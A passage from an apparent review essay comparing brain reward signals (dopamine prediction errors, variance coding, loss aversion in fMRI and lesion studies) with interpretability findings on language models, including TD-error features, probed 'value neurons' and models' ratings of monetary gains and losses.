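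Other pictures signalled an even chance of two different amounts of juice. The slow rise was larger when the two amounts were further apart. Entropy is the same for any even chance between two outcomes, so this result favours variance or standard deviation over entropy, but it does not show which of the two.

Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) proposed in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* that the slow rise could be an artefact of averaging. They started with the standard view that dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors, firing more when things go better than expected and less when they go worse. These neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing rate can't fall far, and a bad surprise changes it less than an equally large good one.

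Suppose the juice is worth 1 and a trained monkey expects p. If the juice arrives, the error is 1 − p, and if it does not, the error is −p. These average to zero over many trials. But if the neurons shrink negative errors by a factor d, which is less than 1, the average becomes:

p(1 − p) − d(1 − p)p = (1 − d) × p(1 − p)

The average response plotted against reward probability forms an arch that peaks at p = 0.5, although the neurons have only signalled ordinary prediction errors. In the learning model that Niv and colleagues used, an error at the time of the juice also changes what the animal expects at slightly earlier moments on later trials. These changes create further errors, which get smaller the earlier they occur. Negative errors are shrunken in the firing rate, so they do not cancel the positive ones when averaged over many trials, and firing appears to climb towards the time of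 the juice. This climb need not occur in any single trial, and its height should depend on how fast the animal learns.

*Evidence that the delay-period activity of dopamine neurons corresponds to reward uncertainty* (2005), a reply from the team that made the recordings, presents data as inconsistent with this explanation. The dispute matters because the rest of the brain receives the firing from one trial at a time, so a climb that exists only in the average cannot signal to the striatum how uncertain the current reward is. Single trials could help settle the question. A real uncertainty signal should appear on each uncertain trial, apart from noise, whereas errors left over from learning should depend on what happened on previous trials.

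In the card game, winning or losing the previous round had no significant effect on activity in the regions that followed expected value. This is some indirect evidence against leftover learning errors as an explanation for the human results. But a study of 19 people could miss a small effect, and this test did not cover every region that followed variance.

Neurons outside the dopamine system also respond to risk. Schultz and colleagues describe recordings from the posterior cingulate cortex, near the midline towards the back of the brain, as monkeys chose between options by moving their eyes. Some options gave an even chance of two amounts of juice. The larger the difference between the two amounts, the more active the neurons were around the time of the eye movement. Unlike the juice pictures and the card game, this task required the animal to choose, so the activity could also reflect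 its preference for an option.

### What the scans show when pooled

Wu and colleagues pooled 28 fMRI studies in an analysis of expected value, variance and skewness. They treated each reported peak of activity as the centre of a blurred patch, to allow for uncertainty about its location, and combined the patches into a score for every point in the brain. They then compared these scores with those from 5,000 sets of randomly placed peaks. The scores measure how closely peaks from different studies cluster, not how strongly a region responded.

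| | Higher expected value | Higher variance | Higher skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 21 | 10 | 4 |
| Participants | 407 | 164 | 92 |
| Ventral striatum score (× 1,000) | 55.6 right, 51.4 left | 13.3 left | 11.5 left |
| Anterior insula score (× 1,000) | 20.0 right, 16.7 left | 13.1 right, 14.1 left | not significant |

The scores depend partly on the number of studies, so they are best compared within a column. For expected value, the ventral striatum has the highest score by a clear margin. For variance, the left anterior insula scores barely higher than the left ventral striatum, and a region under the front of the cingulate cortex scores slightly higher than both, at 14.5. Wu and colleagues emphasise the link between variance and the insula, but their results give little support for assigning variance to the insula and expected value to the striatum.

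The evidence on variance is also weaker than the count of ten studies suggests, because two of them, the 2006 and 2008 papers on the card game, analysed the same 19 people. Many of the expected-value studies did not hold variance constant, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the insula appears in the expected-value column.

The skewness result combines gambles with a rare large gain and gambles with a rare large loss because too few studies separated the two. The individual studies reported activity in the anterior insula, but the locations were too scattered to produce a significant cluster.

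Wu and colleagues interpret the overlap as emotional, with the ventral striatum responding to excitement about a possible large gain and the anterior insula to anxiety about a possible large loss. A high-variance gamble can carry both possibilities, and in an earlier experiment people reported more excitement and more anxiety about such gambles than about low-variance ones with the same expected value. If they are right, activity could follow the arch without any region calculating variance. The card game cannot rule this out. People did not react faster or slower to the second card when variance was high, which argues against simple differences in attention or motivation, but reaction time is a poor measure of excitement or anxiety.

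### How separate the signals are

The strongest evidence that the brain encodes expected reward and variance separately comes from tuning, meaning how activity changes as the gamble changes. In the same people during the same task, researchers have found one signal that rises in a straight line with the probability of reward, as expected reward does, and another that rises and then falls, as variance does. Timing also supports separation in both monkeys and humans, because the signal for expected reward appears before the one for variance, although the variance signal is faster in the orbitofrontal cortex than in the striatum.

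The brain separates expected reward and variance much less by location than by timing. The striatum responds to both, and Schultz and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same cells respond to both or different cells respond to each. This may vary between regions. In O'Neill and Schultz's orbitofrontal recordings, most of the neurons that responded to risk did not respond to value. The same dopamine neurons seem to carry both signals, so a region receiving them would need to use timing to tell them apart.

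Researchers could fit the same linear and inverted-U curves to a language model's activations, using gambles whose expected value and variance vary independently. A search found no study that had done this.

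## Reward anticipation and prediction error in brains and models

Nobody seems to have looked for those curves in a language model, but researchers have looked for two other signals known from neuroscience, reward anticipation and reward prediction error. In 2026 a group of researchers named parts of language models "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons". How well these names fit depends on both what the brain's signals encode and what they do.

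### The monetary incentive delay task

The monetary incentive delay task is the standard test of reward anticipation. A 2023 review, *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants*, counted nine meta-analyses of it. In *Anticipation of Increasing Monetary Reward Selectively Recruits Nucleus Accumbens*, Knutson, Adams and colleagues (2001) scanned eight volunteers, each of whom did 144 six-second trials. In each trial, a shape appeared for a quarter of a second: a circle for a possible gain, a square for a possible loss, or a triangle if no money was at stake. Lines inside the shape showed whether the amount was 20 cents, $1 or $5. After a wait of 2 to 2.5 seconds, a white square flashed for about a fifth of a second. Volunteers won the money, or avoided losing it, if they pressed a button before the white square disappeared. Knutson and colleagues adjusted the length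 of the flash to each person's reaction speed so that everyone would succeed about two-thirds of the time.

The analysis covered only the anticipation period. Compared with having no money at stake, a possible $5 gain significantly increased activity in the right nucleus accumbens, but a possible $5 loss did not. In the right caudate nucleus, activity increased for both.

Comparing gains with losses helps to separate expected value from variance. With a two-thirds chance of success, the expected value is +$3.33 for the $5 gain cue and −$1.67 for the $5 loss cue, but the variance is 5.56 squared dollars for both. Variance alone therefore can't explain the response in the accumbens. Either variance or the amount at stake could explain the response in the caudate.

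Among the eight volunteers, those who felt happier on seeing the $5 gain cue also had more accumbens activity, with a correlation of 0.74. Because the sample is very small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.95. The correlation in the caudate was 0.55, which was not significant but is also not clearly different from 0.74. The researchers had picked both regions for their response to reward cues in the same data.

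The main result has held up better. *Loss anticipation and outcome during the Monetary Incentive Delay Task* describes a meta-analysis in which the accumbens responded on both sides of the brain in healthy people. But reward cues also affect much more of the brain. In *The ICCAM platform study*, 43 people did the task, and the strongest response to reward cues, compared with neutral ones, was in the primary visual cortex. The caudate and anterior insula also responded strongly. Cues that signal money probably attract more attention, so some of the activity that researchers attribute to reward anticipation may come from people looking at the cues more closely.

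Researchers also disagree about whether the accumbens responds mainly to the prospect of a reward or to its arrival. In *Functional imaging of neural responses to expectancy and experience* (2001), people saw a set of three possible amounts and then received one of them. Activity in the accumbens rose with the amount received, at least for the most valuable set, while activity in two other regions followed the expected value of the set. *Reward Processing and Circuit Dysregulation in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reviews evidence for both views. It also reports that accumbens activity falls when an expected reward does not come, which neither view fully explains.

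### The temporal-difference error

A standard learning rule from computer science accounts for all three responses. Suppose a learner estimates, at each moment, how much reward is still to come. Call this estimate V. The temporal-difference (TD) error compares the estimates at two successive moments:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is any reward received in between, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things have turned out better than expected. The learner then corrects the earlier estimate, using a learning rate α:

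V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

Suppose a light flashes at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. Let γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Before the flash, V is zero and stays there, because nothing predicts the flash. At the flash there is no reward yet, so δ = V(flash) − 0. No further reward follows the juice, so δ at the juice is 1 + 0 − V(flash).

| Trial | V(flash) at the start | Error at the flash | Error when the juice is due |
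|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Second | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| After many | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| After many, juice omitted | 1 | +1 | −1 |

As the animal learns, the prediction error moves from the juice to the flash that predicts it, and leaving out the juice produces a negative error at the moment it was due. Schultz, Dayan and Montague pointed out in *A neural substrate of prediction and reward* (1997) that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave in much the same way. They fire a burst at unexpected juice. After training, they fire at the cue instead, hardly respond to the juice, and pause if it does not arrive.

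The rule also shows why the scans are hard to interpret. In the monetary incentive delay task, V is the same before every cue because the volunteer does not know which cue is coming. The error at the cue is therefore the cue's expected value minus a constant, so an accumbens response that grows with the possible gain could reflect either the expected value or the prediction error. The two can be distinguished only at the outcome, where the error on a $5 gain trial is +$1.67 after a success and −$3.33 after a miss.

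### Qualifications to the dopamine account

In mice, dopamine neurons seem to calculate reward prediction error from the input of one type of cell in the striatum, so a circuit of only two cell types may be enough to do the subtraction. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* reports on this finding, which comes from an October 2025 preprint by Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard.

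Other findings complicate the simple account, in which an animal learns V only from what followed its own past actions. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* describes recordings from two macaques doing a task in which each first choice usually led to one situation and occasionally to another. Suppose the animal picks option A, but a rare transition takes it to the situation that usually follows option B, and it gets a reward there. A simple learner would then prefer A, but an animal that understands the task should prefer B, which usually leads to that situation. In the caudate, the value signals for the two options flipped after rare transitions, as expected if the animals used their knowledge of the task.

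Researchers also dispute what dopamine signals. Dabney and colleagues proposed in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020) that some dopamine neurons learn more optimistic expectations than others. Together, the neurons would represent the range and spread of possible rewards as well as the average. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman argued in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns. In the rule above, it would act more like α than δ. Dopamine also isn't specific to reward. Knutson and colleagues note that stress can raise its release in the accumbens of rats.

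Most of the evidence in people is indirect. fMRI does not measure dopamine, and Knutson and colleagues suggest only that dopamine release may explain part of the accumbens response. EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, is also indirect. In 2002 the neuroscientist Clay Holroyd proposed that prediction errors carried by dopamine produce an EEG response that grows with surprise. According to The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy learning theory validated 20 years later*, his early test did not find this pattern, but a much later replication did. Holroyd attributes the first result to low statistical power.

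### TD errors while a model learns from its prompt

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues carried out the first detailed search for TD errors in a large language model. They studied in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. Their main model was Meta's Llama 3 70B, and they used three tasks.

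In the first task, Llama chose left or right, reached an apple or an orange, then chose again and received points. It played 30 rounds, with random moves in the first seven, and the prompt included all earlier rounds. Llama often found the best route. A temporal difference (TD) learning model fitted its choices better than a model based only on the next reward.

Demircan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each of Llama's 80 layers and compared the features with the errors of a simulated TD learner. One feature in layer 34 correlated with the TD error at 0.58, and its activation jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or the routes halfway through. Setting this feature to zero made Llama score worse and behave less like a TD learner. As a control, the researchers zeroed the feature in the same layer that was least related to the error, which did not make Llama's choices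 less like a TD learner's.

In the second task, Llama had to predict the moves of a simulated learner searching for a goal on a five-by-five grid. Llama did better with the true rewards in the prompt than with random ones, so it was not just memorising sequences of moves. Zeroing four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error made the predictions clearly worse, while zeroing four unrelated features had little effect.

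A simpler strategy, copying what happened in the most successful earlier round, could explain some of this. In the version of the paper published in 2025, Demircan and colleagues tested this on a seven-by-seven grid with a new starting point in each round. Copying then did little better than chance, but Llama still predicted the moves well. The researchers also repeated most of the analyses on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Neither was as good as Llama at the apple-and-orange task, but their features followed the TD error about as closely as Llama's did.

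The third task had no rewards. Llama read a long list of words, generated by a random walk around a network of 15 words in three clusters, and predicted the next word. A TD learner can learn such a network by predicting which words will come up soon instead of predicting reward. Llama's features had a correlation of 0.60 with this kind of TD error, compared with 0.18 for how surprising the next word was. Zeroing the best feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3%, close to the maximum possible 25%, to 18.9%. These signals may therefore be prediction errors in general, with reward as one case. Some neuroscientists have suggested the same about dopamine.

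The correlations are probably somewhat too high, since each comes from the best-matching feature among many. Demircan and colleagues also trained separate autoencoders for each task, so they could not test whether the same feature represents the TD error in all three.

### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons"

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) studied models solving problems, mostly in mathematics. They use "neuron" to mean one number in the residual stream. The reward is 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The value of an unfinished solution is therefore the probability that the model will reach the correct answer if it continues from there.

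To find value neurons, they trained a small neural network as a probe on the activations of one layer. At each token, the probe estimated the chance of success. The training made successive estimates agree with each other and the last one agree with the actual result:

δ = γV(next) − V(now) during the solution, and δ = r − V(last) at the end

with γ just below 1 and the sum of the squared errors as the loss. This is TD learning, but the probe is doing it, and the language model's weights do not change.

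Xu and colleagues then ranked the residual-stream numbers by the total size of the probe's weights on each, and removed the lowest-ranked ones from the probe's input. They used the AUC to measure how well the rest predicted success before the model had written anything. The AUC is the probability that a question the model will get right receives a higher estimate than one it will get wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. It hardly fell even after they had removed 99% of the numbers, and they called the remaining 1% value neurons. In a model with 7 billion parameters, these are about 36 of the 3,584 numbers in a layer.

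This result shows that a few numbers in the residual stream are enough to predict success, but many others may carry copies of the same information. A probe restricted to a random 1% of the numbers would help settle whether they do, but the paper does not report one.

The predictions are only modestly accurate. Across four models and two sets of questions, value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a simpler probe that used the whole residual stream. Question length alone, which can be measured without access to the model's activations, had an average AUC of 0.62. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, length was a better predictor than the value neurons on both mathematics problems (0.77 vs. 0.71) and science questions (0.65 vs. 0.63). Part of the signal may therefore reflect a tendency for long questions to be hard. Once the model had finished its answer, the AUC was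 mostly above 0.8.

To find dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues split each solution into paragraphs. After each paragraph, they had the model finish the problem several times and counted how often it was right. The TD error for a paragraph is the change in this success rate. If 3 out of 10 attempts succeed before a paragraph and 8 out of 10 after it, the error is about +0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors and pruned it in the same way. A small set of numbers again did about as well as the full set.

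One of these, number 1517 in layer 5, rose sharply in two solutions when the model found a key step and dropped in two others when the model made a mistake. These are chosen examples, and the overall correlation is much weaker. When Xu and colleagues used only paragraphs that changed the success rate by more than 0.3, the predicted and actual errors for one model had an average rank correlation of 0.28 across layers. The correlation was 0.15 with a cutoff of 0.1, which includes many more ordinary paragraphs.

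The signal is still useful. Xu and colleagues had models write four versions of each paragraph, and the researchers' program kept the one that the second probe rated highest. Average accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when a version was picked at random. Because the program made the selection, this result does not show that the models themselves use the signal.

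### Zeroing the value neurons

To test whether the model depends on its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% in a single layer to zero. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 that normally solves 75.2% of MATH500. For comparison, they zeroed a random 1%, the 1% with the largest weights, and the 1% ranked highest by Wanda, a pruning method that uses both weights and activations.

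| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% |

Average accuracy was 76.4% after zeroing the 1% of numbers most important to a probe trained to predict the next token instead of success. A number can therefore be important to a probe without being important to the model.

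An accuracy of 1.2% could mean that the model no longer worked at all. Xu and colleagues checked this for layer 2 with two tests of factual recall. Zeroing the value neurons raised accuracy from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and lowered it from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. On two further reasoning tests, accuracy fell by 40.2 and 16.0 percentage points, so the damage in layer 2 was selective. They report no such check for layer 5, where the drop was largest.

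Answer length could also explain this selectivity. A factual answer is usually a few words, while a mathematical solution can run to hundreds of tokens. If the damage gave each token a 0.2% chance of ruining the answer, a 10-token answer would survive 98% of the time and a 500-token solution only 37% of the time. It is also unclear why a signal for expected success should matter for mathematics but not for facts, since a model can be right or wrong about either. The test shows that mathematics depends on these numbers more than recall does, but not that this is because they encode expected success.

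Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and name two confounds. Probes trained on different sets of solutions might select different numbers, and value neurons overlap with the few numbers in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. Setting one of these large numbers to zero is a much bigger disturbance than setting a typical one to zero, and comparing value neurons with a random 1% does not account for this.

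The paper also reports several related controls in layer 2. Zeroing numbers picked by a standard criterion for massive activations left accuracy on MATH500 at 76.0%. Zeroing "rogue dimensions", which dominate comparisons between activations, lowered it to 65.8%. Both are far above 37.0%, so activation size probably doesn't fully explain the result. A more direct control would be to zero other numbers with the same typical activations as the value neurons.

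The value neurons of the original Qwen model overlapped with those of two versions that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers. At the 1% level, each version shared about 44% of its value neurons with the original, compared with 1% expected by chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that the signal exists before any training with rewards. But the same confound applies here, because models with a common origin probably also share their largest activations, which could produce much of the overlap.

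They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication, but do not report its results.

### What the signals encode

The strongest similarity between brains and models is that dopamine firing and the errors in both model studies roughly follow the formula δ = r + γV(next) − V(now). Xu and colleagues say the names they use describe a computational role, and that the analogy does not establish a biological correspondence.

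However, the reward in Xu and colleagues' study is a correct answer, whereas monkeys received juice and Knutson's volunteers received money. Suppose a model has to calculate the expected value of a gamble that loses $50 on average. If the model is good at arithmetic, its chance of answering correctly is close to 1, so the value neurons should indicate a high value even though the gamble is bad. The signal reflects the model's chance of success at its task, whatever the payoffs in the text. It is closer to confidence than to the anticipation of a gain, and it is not evidence that a model represents the expected value of a gamble.

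Some evidence suggests that correctness and reward are connected inside models. *How's it going? Reinforcement learning in language models*, which reports work at New York University with David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, describes models trained to navigate a maze of emoji. Landing on one emoji brought a reward, and landing on another brought a penalty. The researchers extracted a direction that separated rewarded moves from penalised ones. The same direction also separated right from wrong answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, even among answers given with similar confidence. Steering with it also affected models that had never seen the maze. Training with rewards may therefore use a general signal, already present in the model, for how well things are going. If so, the word "reward" would be less misleading, but the signal would still not be a measure of payoffs.

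The model studies also differ in how closely their findings match dopamine activity. The clearest sign of a TD error is that it moves from the reward to the cue as the animal learns. Xu and colleagues did not test for this, and their result may reflect differences in the text between paragraphs with a key insight and paragraphs with a mistake. Demircan and colleagues come closer because they followed a model as it learned and found a feature that changed when the rewards did.

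### What the signals do

Most accounts of dopamine hold that the prediction error drives learning by changing the strength of connections between neurons, so that the animal expects more or less reward next time. A deployed language model does not learn this way, because its weights stay fixed however large the error is. During training, a separate program calculates the weight changes from the final results, and it does not need a prediction-error signal inside the model.

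The best reply is that a model can learn without changing its weights. When it processes a new token, it can use the activations stored at all earlier tokens. An error recorded after one move could therefore change the estimates the model uses for a later move, with the updated V held in the activations. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is possible for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The networks in that study were small and trained for the purpose. The zeroing tests by Demircan and colleagues are evidence that something similar happens in an ordinary language model.

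An estimate of success could also be useful within a single answer. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built a direction for this estimate in Qwen3-8B, using conversations in which an assistant has to guess a hidden rule. The direction is the average activation after the assistant's text satisfied the rule minus the average before. On hard mathematics problems, steering towards low value made the model go back and correct itself more often, and steering towards high value made it do so less. The signal therefore affects whether the model continues with an approach. But the direction represents expected value (V) rather than prediction error (δ), and changing approach within one answer is different from learning for the next.

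This reply works better for Demircan and colleagues' features than for the dopamine neurons. Llama received points round after round and could learn from them, whereas a model working through one mathematics problem receives no reward until it has finished, if at all. Xu and colleagues also never zeroed the dopamine neurons to see what the model would do without them. When they zeroed 20% of the value neurons in earlier layers, dopamine neuron 1517 stopped tracking the prediction error. This shows that the neuron depends on those layers, but it doesn't test whether anything depends on the neuron.

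A direct test would use a task with repeated rewards, such as the one with the apple and the orange. After the model picks "left", a researcher could raise the supposed error signal without changing the points in the prompt. If the signal works as dopamine is thought to, the model should pick "left" more often in later rounds, and lowering the signal should make it pick "left" less often.

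## Losses in brains and in the choices of language models

In the temporal-difference rule, losing $10 counts exactly as much as winning $10. Most people do not choose that way. They typically refuse a coin toss unless they could win about twice as much as they could lose. Prospect theory attributes this to loss aversion, which the coefficient λ measures. (Loss chasing, in which gamblers bet more to win back what they have lost, is a different behaviour.)

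Neuroscientists disagree about whether loss aversion comes from a separate brain signal for losses or from a single value signal that responds more steeply to losses than to gains. It is unclear whether language models are loss averse at all.

### Coin tosses in a scanner

In *The Neural Basis of Loss Aversion in Decision-Making Under Risk*, Tom, Fox and colleagues (2007) scanned 16 people while they considered coin tosses. Each toss offered an even chance of winning between $10 and $40 or losing between $5 and $20. The researchers paired each of 16 gains with each of 16 losses, making 256 combinations. Participants could strongly accept, weakly accept, weakly reject or strongly reject each toss. They saw no results in the scanner, but they knew three of their decisions would count for real money.

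To measure loss aversion, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to each person's answers:

log-odds of accepting = c + w_gain × gain − w_loss × loss

λ = w_loss / w_gain

The median λ was 1.93, and individual values ranged from 0.99 to 6.75. On average, participants were indifferent when the possible gain was twice the possible loss.

This λ could also reflect a dislike of variance. For an even chance of winning G or losing L, the variance is ((G + L)/2)². A larger possible loss lowers the expected value and raises the variance, and someone who avoids variance dislikes both changes. A larger possible gain raises both, so the two effects partly cancel. For someone who follows the mean-variance rule with b = 0.01 and has no special aversion to losses, an extra dollar of loss would matter 2.2 times as much as an extra dollar of gain in the middle of the range, with a $25 gain and a $12.50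 loss. Gambles that offer only gains can separate the two explanations, because loss aversion does not affect them, but this task had none.

As the possible gain grew, activity rose in the striatum, the vmPFC, the midbrain and several other areas. As the possible loss grew, activity fell in many of the same areas, and Tom and colleagues found no region where it rose. In the parts of the striatum that responded to both gains and losses, activity fell more per dollar of possible loss than it rose per dollar of possible gain in 14 of the 16 people. The same was true for 13 of the 16 in the parts of the vmPFC that responded to both. People with a larger difference between the two rates in the ventral striatum had a higher λ.

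If fear or anxiety causes loss aversion, the amygdala or the anterior insula should become more active as the possible loss grows. The researchers compared the worst gambles with the best ones. Even with a very lenient threshold, only two isolated voxels in the insula and none in the amygdala were more active for the worst gambles. They concluded that one system probably handles both gains and losses, although they warned against reading too much into null results from fMRI. A study of 16 people can easily miss a weak signal. The insula result is also surprising because other experiments link the insula to variance, which grows with the possible loss in this task.

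The steeper slope for losses could also come from the ranges of the amounts on offer. The gains covered a range of $30 and the losses a range of only $15. A brain region that adjusts its response to each range would respond twice as steeply to each dollar of loss as to each dollar of gain, even without loss aversion.

### Evidence for a separate loss signal

The best evidence that loss aversion depends on the amygdala comes from people with brain damage. De Martino, Camerer and Adolphs (2010), in *Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion*, tested two people with damage to the amygdala on both sides. Both responded normally to changes in a gamble's expected value and risk but were much less loss averse than matched controls. Their normal response to risk makes it less likely that they had stopped caring about variance. De Martino and colleagues suggest that the amygdala holds people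 back from actions that could turn out badly.

Two patients is a very small sample, and results from similar patients are more complicated. In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) studied two people whose amygdalas had degenerated completely because of a rare congenital disease. They gambled more than controls but still showed the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are described as losses instead of gains. This does not contradict the finding on loss aversion because, as Tom and colleagues point out, prospect theory explains framing mainly by the curvature of the value function, not by loss aversion (λ). Talmi and colleagues also caution that studying people with this disease may not be a clean test of what the amygdala does.

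Brain scans have produced mixed results. Canessa, Motterlini and colleagues (2013), in *The Functional and Structural Neural Basis of Individual Differences in Loss Aversion*, found some regions that responded in opposite directions to gains and losses and others that responded to only one of them. *The Effect of Wealth Shocks on Loss Aversion* describes a loss-aversion network of the striatum, the amygdala and part of the cingulate cortex. In *Emotion-induced loss aversion and striatal-amygdala coupling in low-anxious individuals*, activity in a cluster that included the right amygdala rose as gambles got better, whereas a fear signal should fall.

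The finding that amygdala damage reduces loss aversion does not have to conflict with the lack of a loss signal there in fMRI scans. The amygdala could affect how steeply the value signal falls as the possible loss grows without becoming more active itself. It could also contain some cells that fire more for losses and others that fire less, whose signals would cancel out in a scan.

### Seventy analyses of one dataset

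A larger experiment tested several of these claims. In *fMRI data of mixed gambles*, Botvinik-Nezer, Iwanir and colleagues (2019) published scans of 108 people who did versions of the coin-toss task for Israeli shekels. All of them saw possible losses of 5 to 20 shekels. Half saw possible gains of 10 to 40 shekels, as in the original design, and the other half saw gains of 5 to 20. De Martino's and Canessa's groups had also used equal ranges for gains and losses, which might explain why their results differed from Tom's.

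In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave these scans to 70 research teams. Each team used its usual methods to test the same nine hypotheses and answered yes or no to each. The table covers eight of the hypotheses and shows the share of teams that reported a significant effect for each.

| Hypothesis | Gains of 10 to 40 | Gains of 5 to 20 |
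|---|---|---|
| vmPFC activity rises with the possible gain | 37.1% | 21.4% |
| Ventral striatum activity rises with the possible gain | 22.9% | 32.9% |
| vmPFC activity falls with the possible loss | 84.3% | 32.9% |
| Amygdala activity rises with the possible loss | 5.7% | 5.7% |

The ninth hypothesis was that the amygdala responds more strongly to losses when gains and losses have the same range. Again, only 4 of the 70 teams (5.7%) found this.

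No two teams analysed the data in the same way. Teams with smoother brain maps were more likely to report an effect. Four teams' regressions did not properly separate the effect of the gain from the brain's general response to the task, so the effect appeared reversed.

The brain maps agreed more than the yes-or-no answers did. *Go Figure*, a paper on how neuroscientists display their results, argues that people who cite the study often overlook this. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps before applying any threshold, they found that vmPFC activity fell in both groups as the possible loss grew. They found no rise in amygdala activity in either group. Some voxels elsewhere became more active as the possible loss grew, so Tom and colleagues may have found no such region because their sample was small.

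The best-supported finding about losses is therefore that vmPFC activity falls as the possible loss grows, at least when gains run about twice as high as losses. The evidence is weaker when gains and losses span the same range, although both groups faced the same losses. The vmPFC may respond to a loss in relation to the gains on offer, or equal ranges may make the choices too easy. Someone who wants a gain at least twice the loss would accept about half of the gambles in the original design but only about one in eight with equal ranges, and could refuse most of the equal-range gambles without much thought.

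The nine hypotheses did not cover the effect of losses on the striatum, or whether activity falls more steeply with losses than it rises with gains. The latter is the brain pattern that would correspond most directly to λ, and the evidence for it still comes mainly from smaller studies. *Emotion-induced loss aversion* also found a stronger response to losses than to gains.

### How models rate gains and losses

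A researcher has to check that a language model is loss averse before looking for the cause. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) tested ten models. Nine were chat models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and xAI. The tenth was the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has not had the training that turns a model into an assistant.

The models rated how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 on a 50:50 gamble, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Marks and Vollberg ran each chat model 30 times, with each outcome in a separate prompt. They treat the ratings as a sign of how a model values outcomes, not as evidence that it feels anything. They then fitted these curves:

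rating = β_gain × x^ρ_gain for a gain of x, and −β_loss × x^ρ_loss for a loss of x

β is the size of the rating at £1. ρ describes the curvature: at 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating, and near 0, the amount hardly matters. For the nine chat models, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37, compared with a standard estimate of 0.88 from human choices. With a ρ of 0.2, a £10 win gets a rating only 1.6 times as high as a £1 win.

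Eight of the nine chat models gave gains more weight than equal losses. The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, did so only above about £2. The difference was largest in Gemini 3 Flash, which rated wins of £6 to £12 at about +50 on average and losses of the same size at about −26. In an experiment with the same design, people gave gains and losses about equal weight. The models' ratings therefore differ both from human ratings and from human choices, which show loss aversion.

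The base model also favoured gains, with a β of 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses. If this result holds up, training a model to be agreeable cannot fully explain the pattern. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may learn it from human writing, in which positive words are more common than negative ones. The base model's result is preliminary because its ratings came from an earlier round with slightly different prompts.

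### Ratings change when models can compare

Marks and Vollberg also tested Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano in two other conditions. In one, the prompt included the model's earlier answers. In the other, the model rated all the outcomes in a single list. The £1 ratings in the table are the fitted values of β, and the £10 ratings follow from the fitted curves.

| Model | What the prompt contained | £1 gain / loss | £10 gain / loss |
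|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | One outcome | +18.4 / −15.3 | +29 / −23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | One outcome and earlier answers | +11.0 / −12.5 | +40 / −42 |
| Kimi K2.5 | All outcomes | +4.6 / −5.9 | +42 / −44 |
| GPT-5 nano | One outcome | +26.7 / −23.0 | +39 / −34 |
| GPT-5 nano | One outcome and earlier answers | +20.8 / −16.2 | +46 / −46 |
| GPT-5 nano | All outcomes | +1.6 / −1.6 | +15 / −15 |

When the models rated all the outcomes together, ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so the ratings were nearly proportional to the amounts. The preference for gains disappeared in GPT-5 nano and reversed slightly in Kimi.

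Asking for a list also changes the format of the answer, which could lead a model to spread out its ratings. Some of GPT-5 nano's ratings may have repeated the amount in the prompt, which would produce a straight line. Marks and Vollberg checked for such answers and reached the same conclusions after removing all the flagged trials. The condition with earlier answers kept the original format, and the ratings still moved towards a straight line, though less far.

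In a second experiment, Marks and Vollberg asked the same two models about percentage changes in a share price. The models again favoured gains when they saw one outcome at a time, and the difference disappeared in both other conditions. But the researchers tested only two models this way, so it is unclear how general the effect of comparison is.

### Loss aversion in the models' choices

The same models also chose between 50:50 gambles and sure amounts. In the main version, a third of the 90 gambles could end in either a gain or a loss, a third offered only gains, and a third only losses. This mixture makes it easier than in Tom and colleagues' task to separate aversion to losses from a general preference for safe options.

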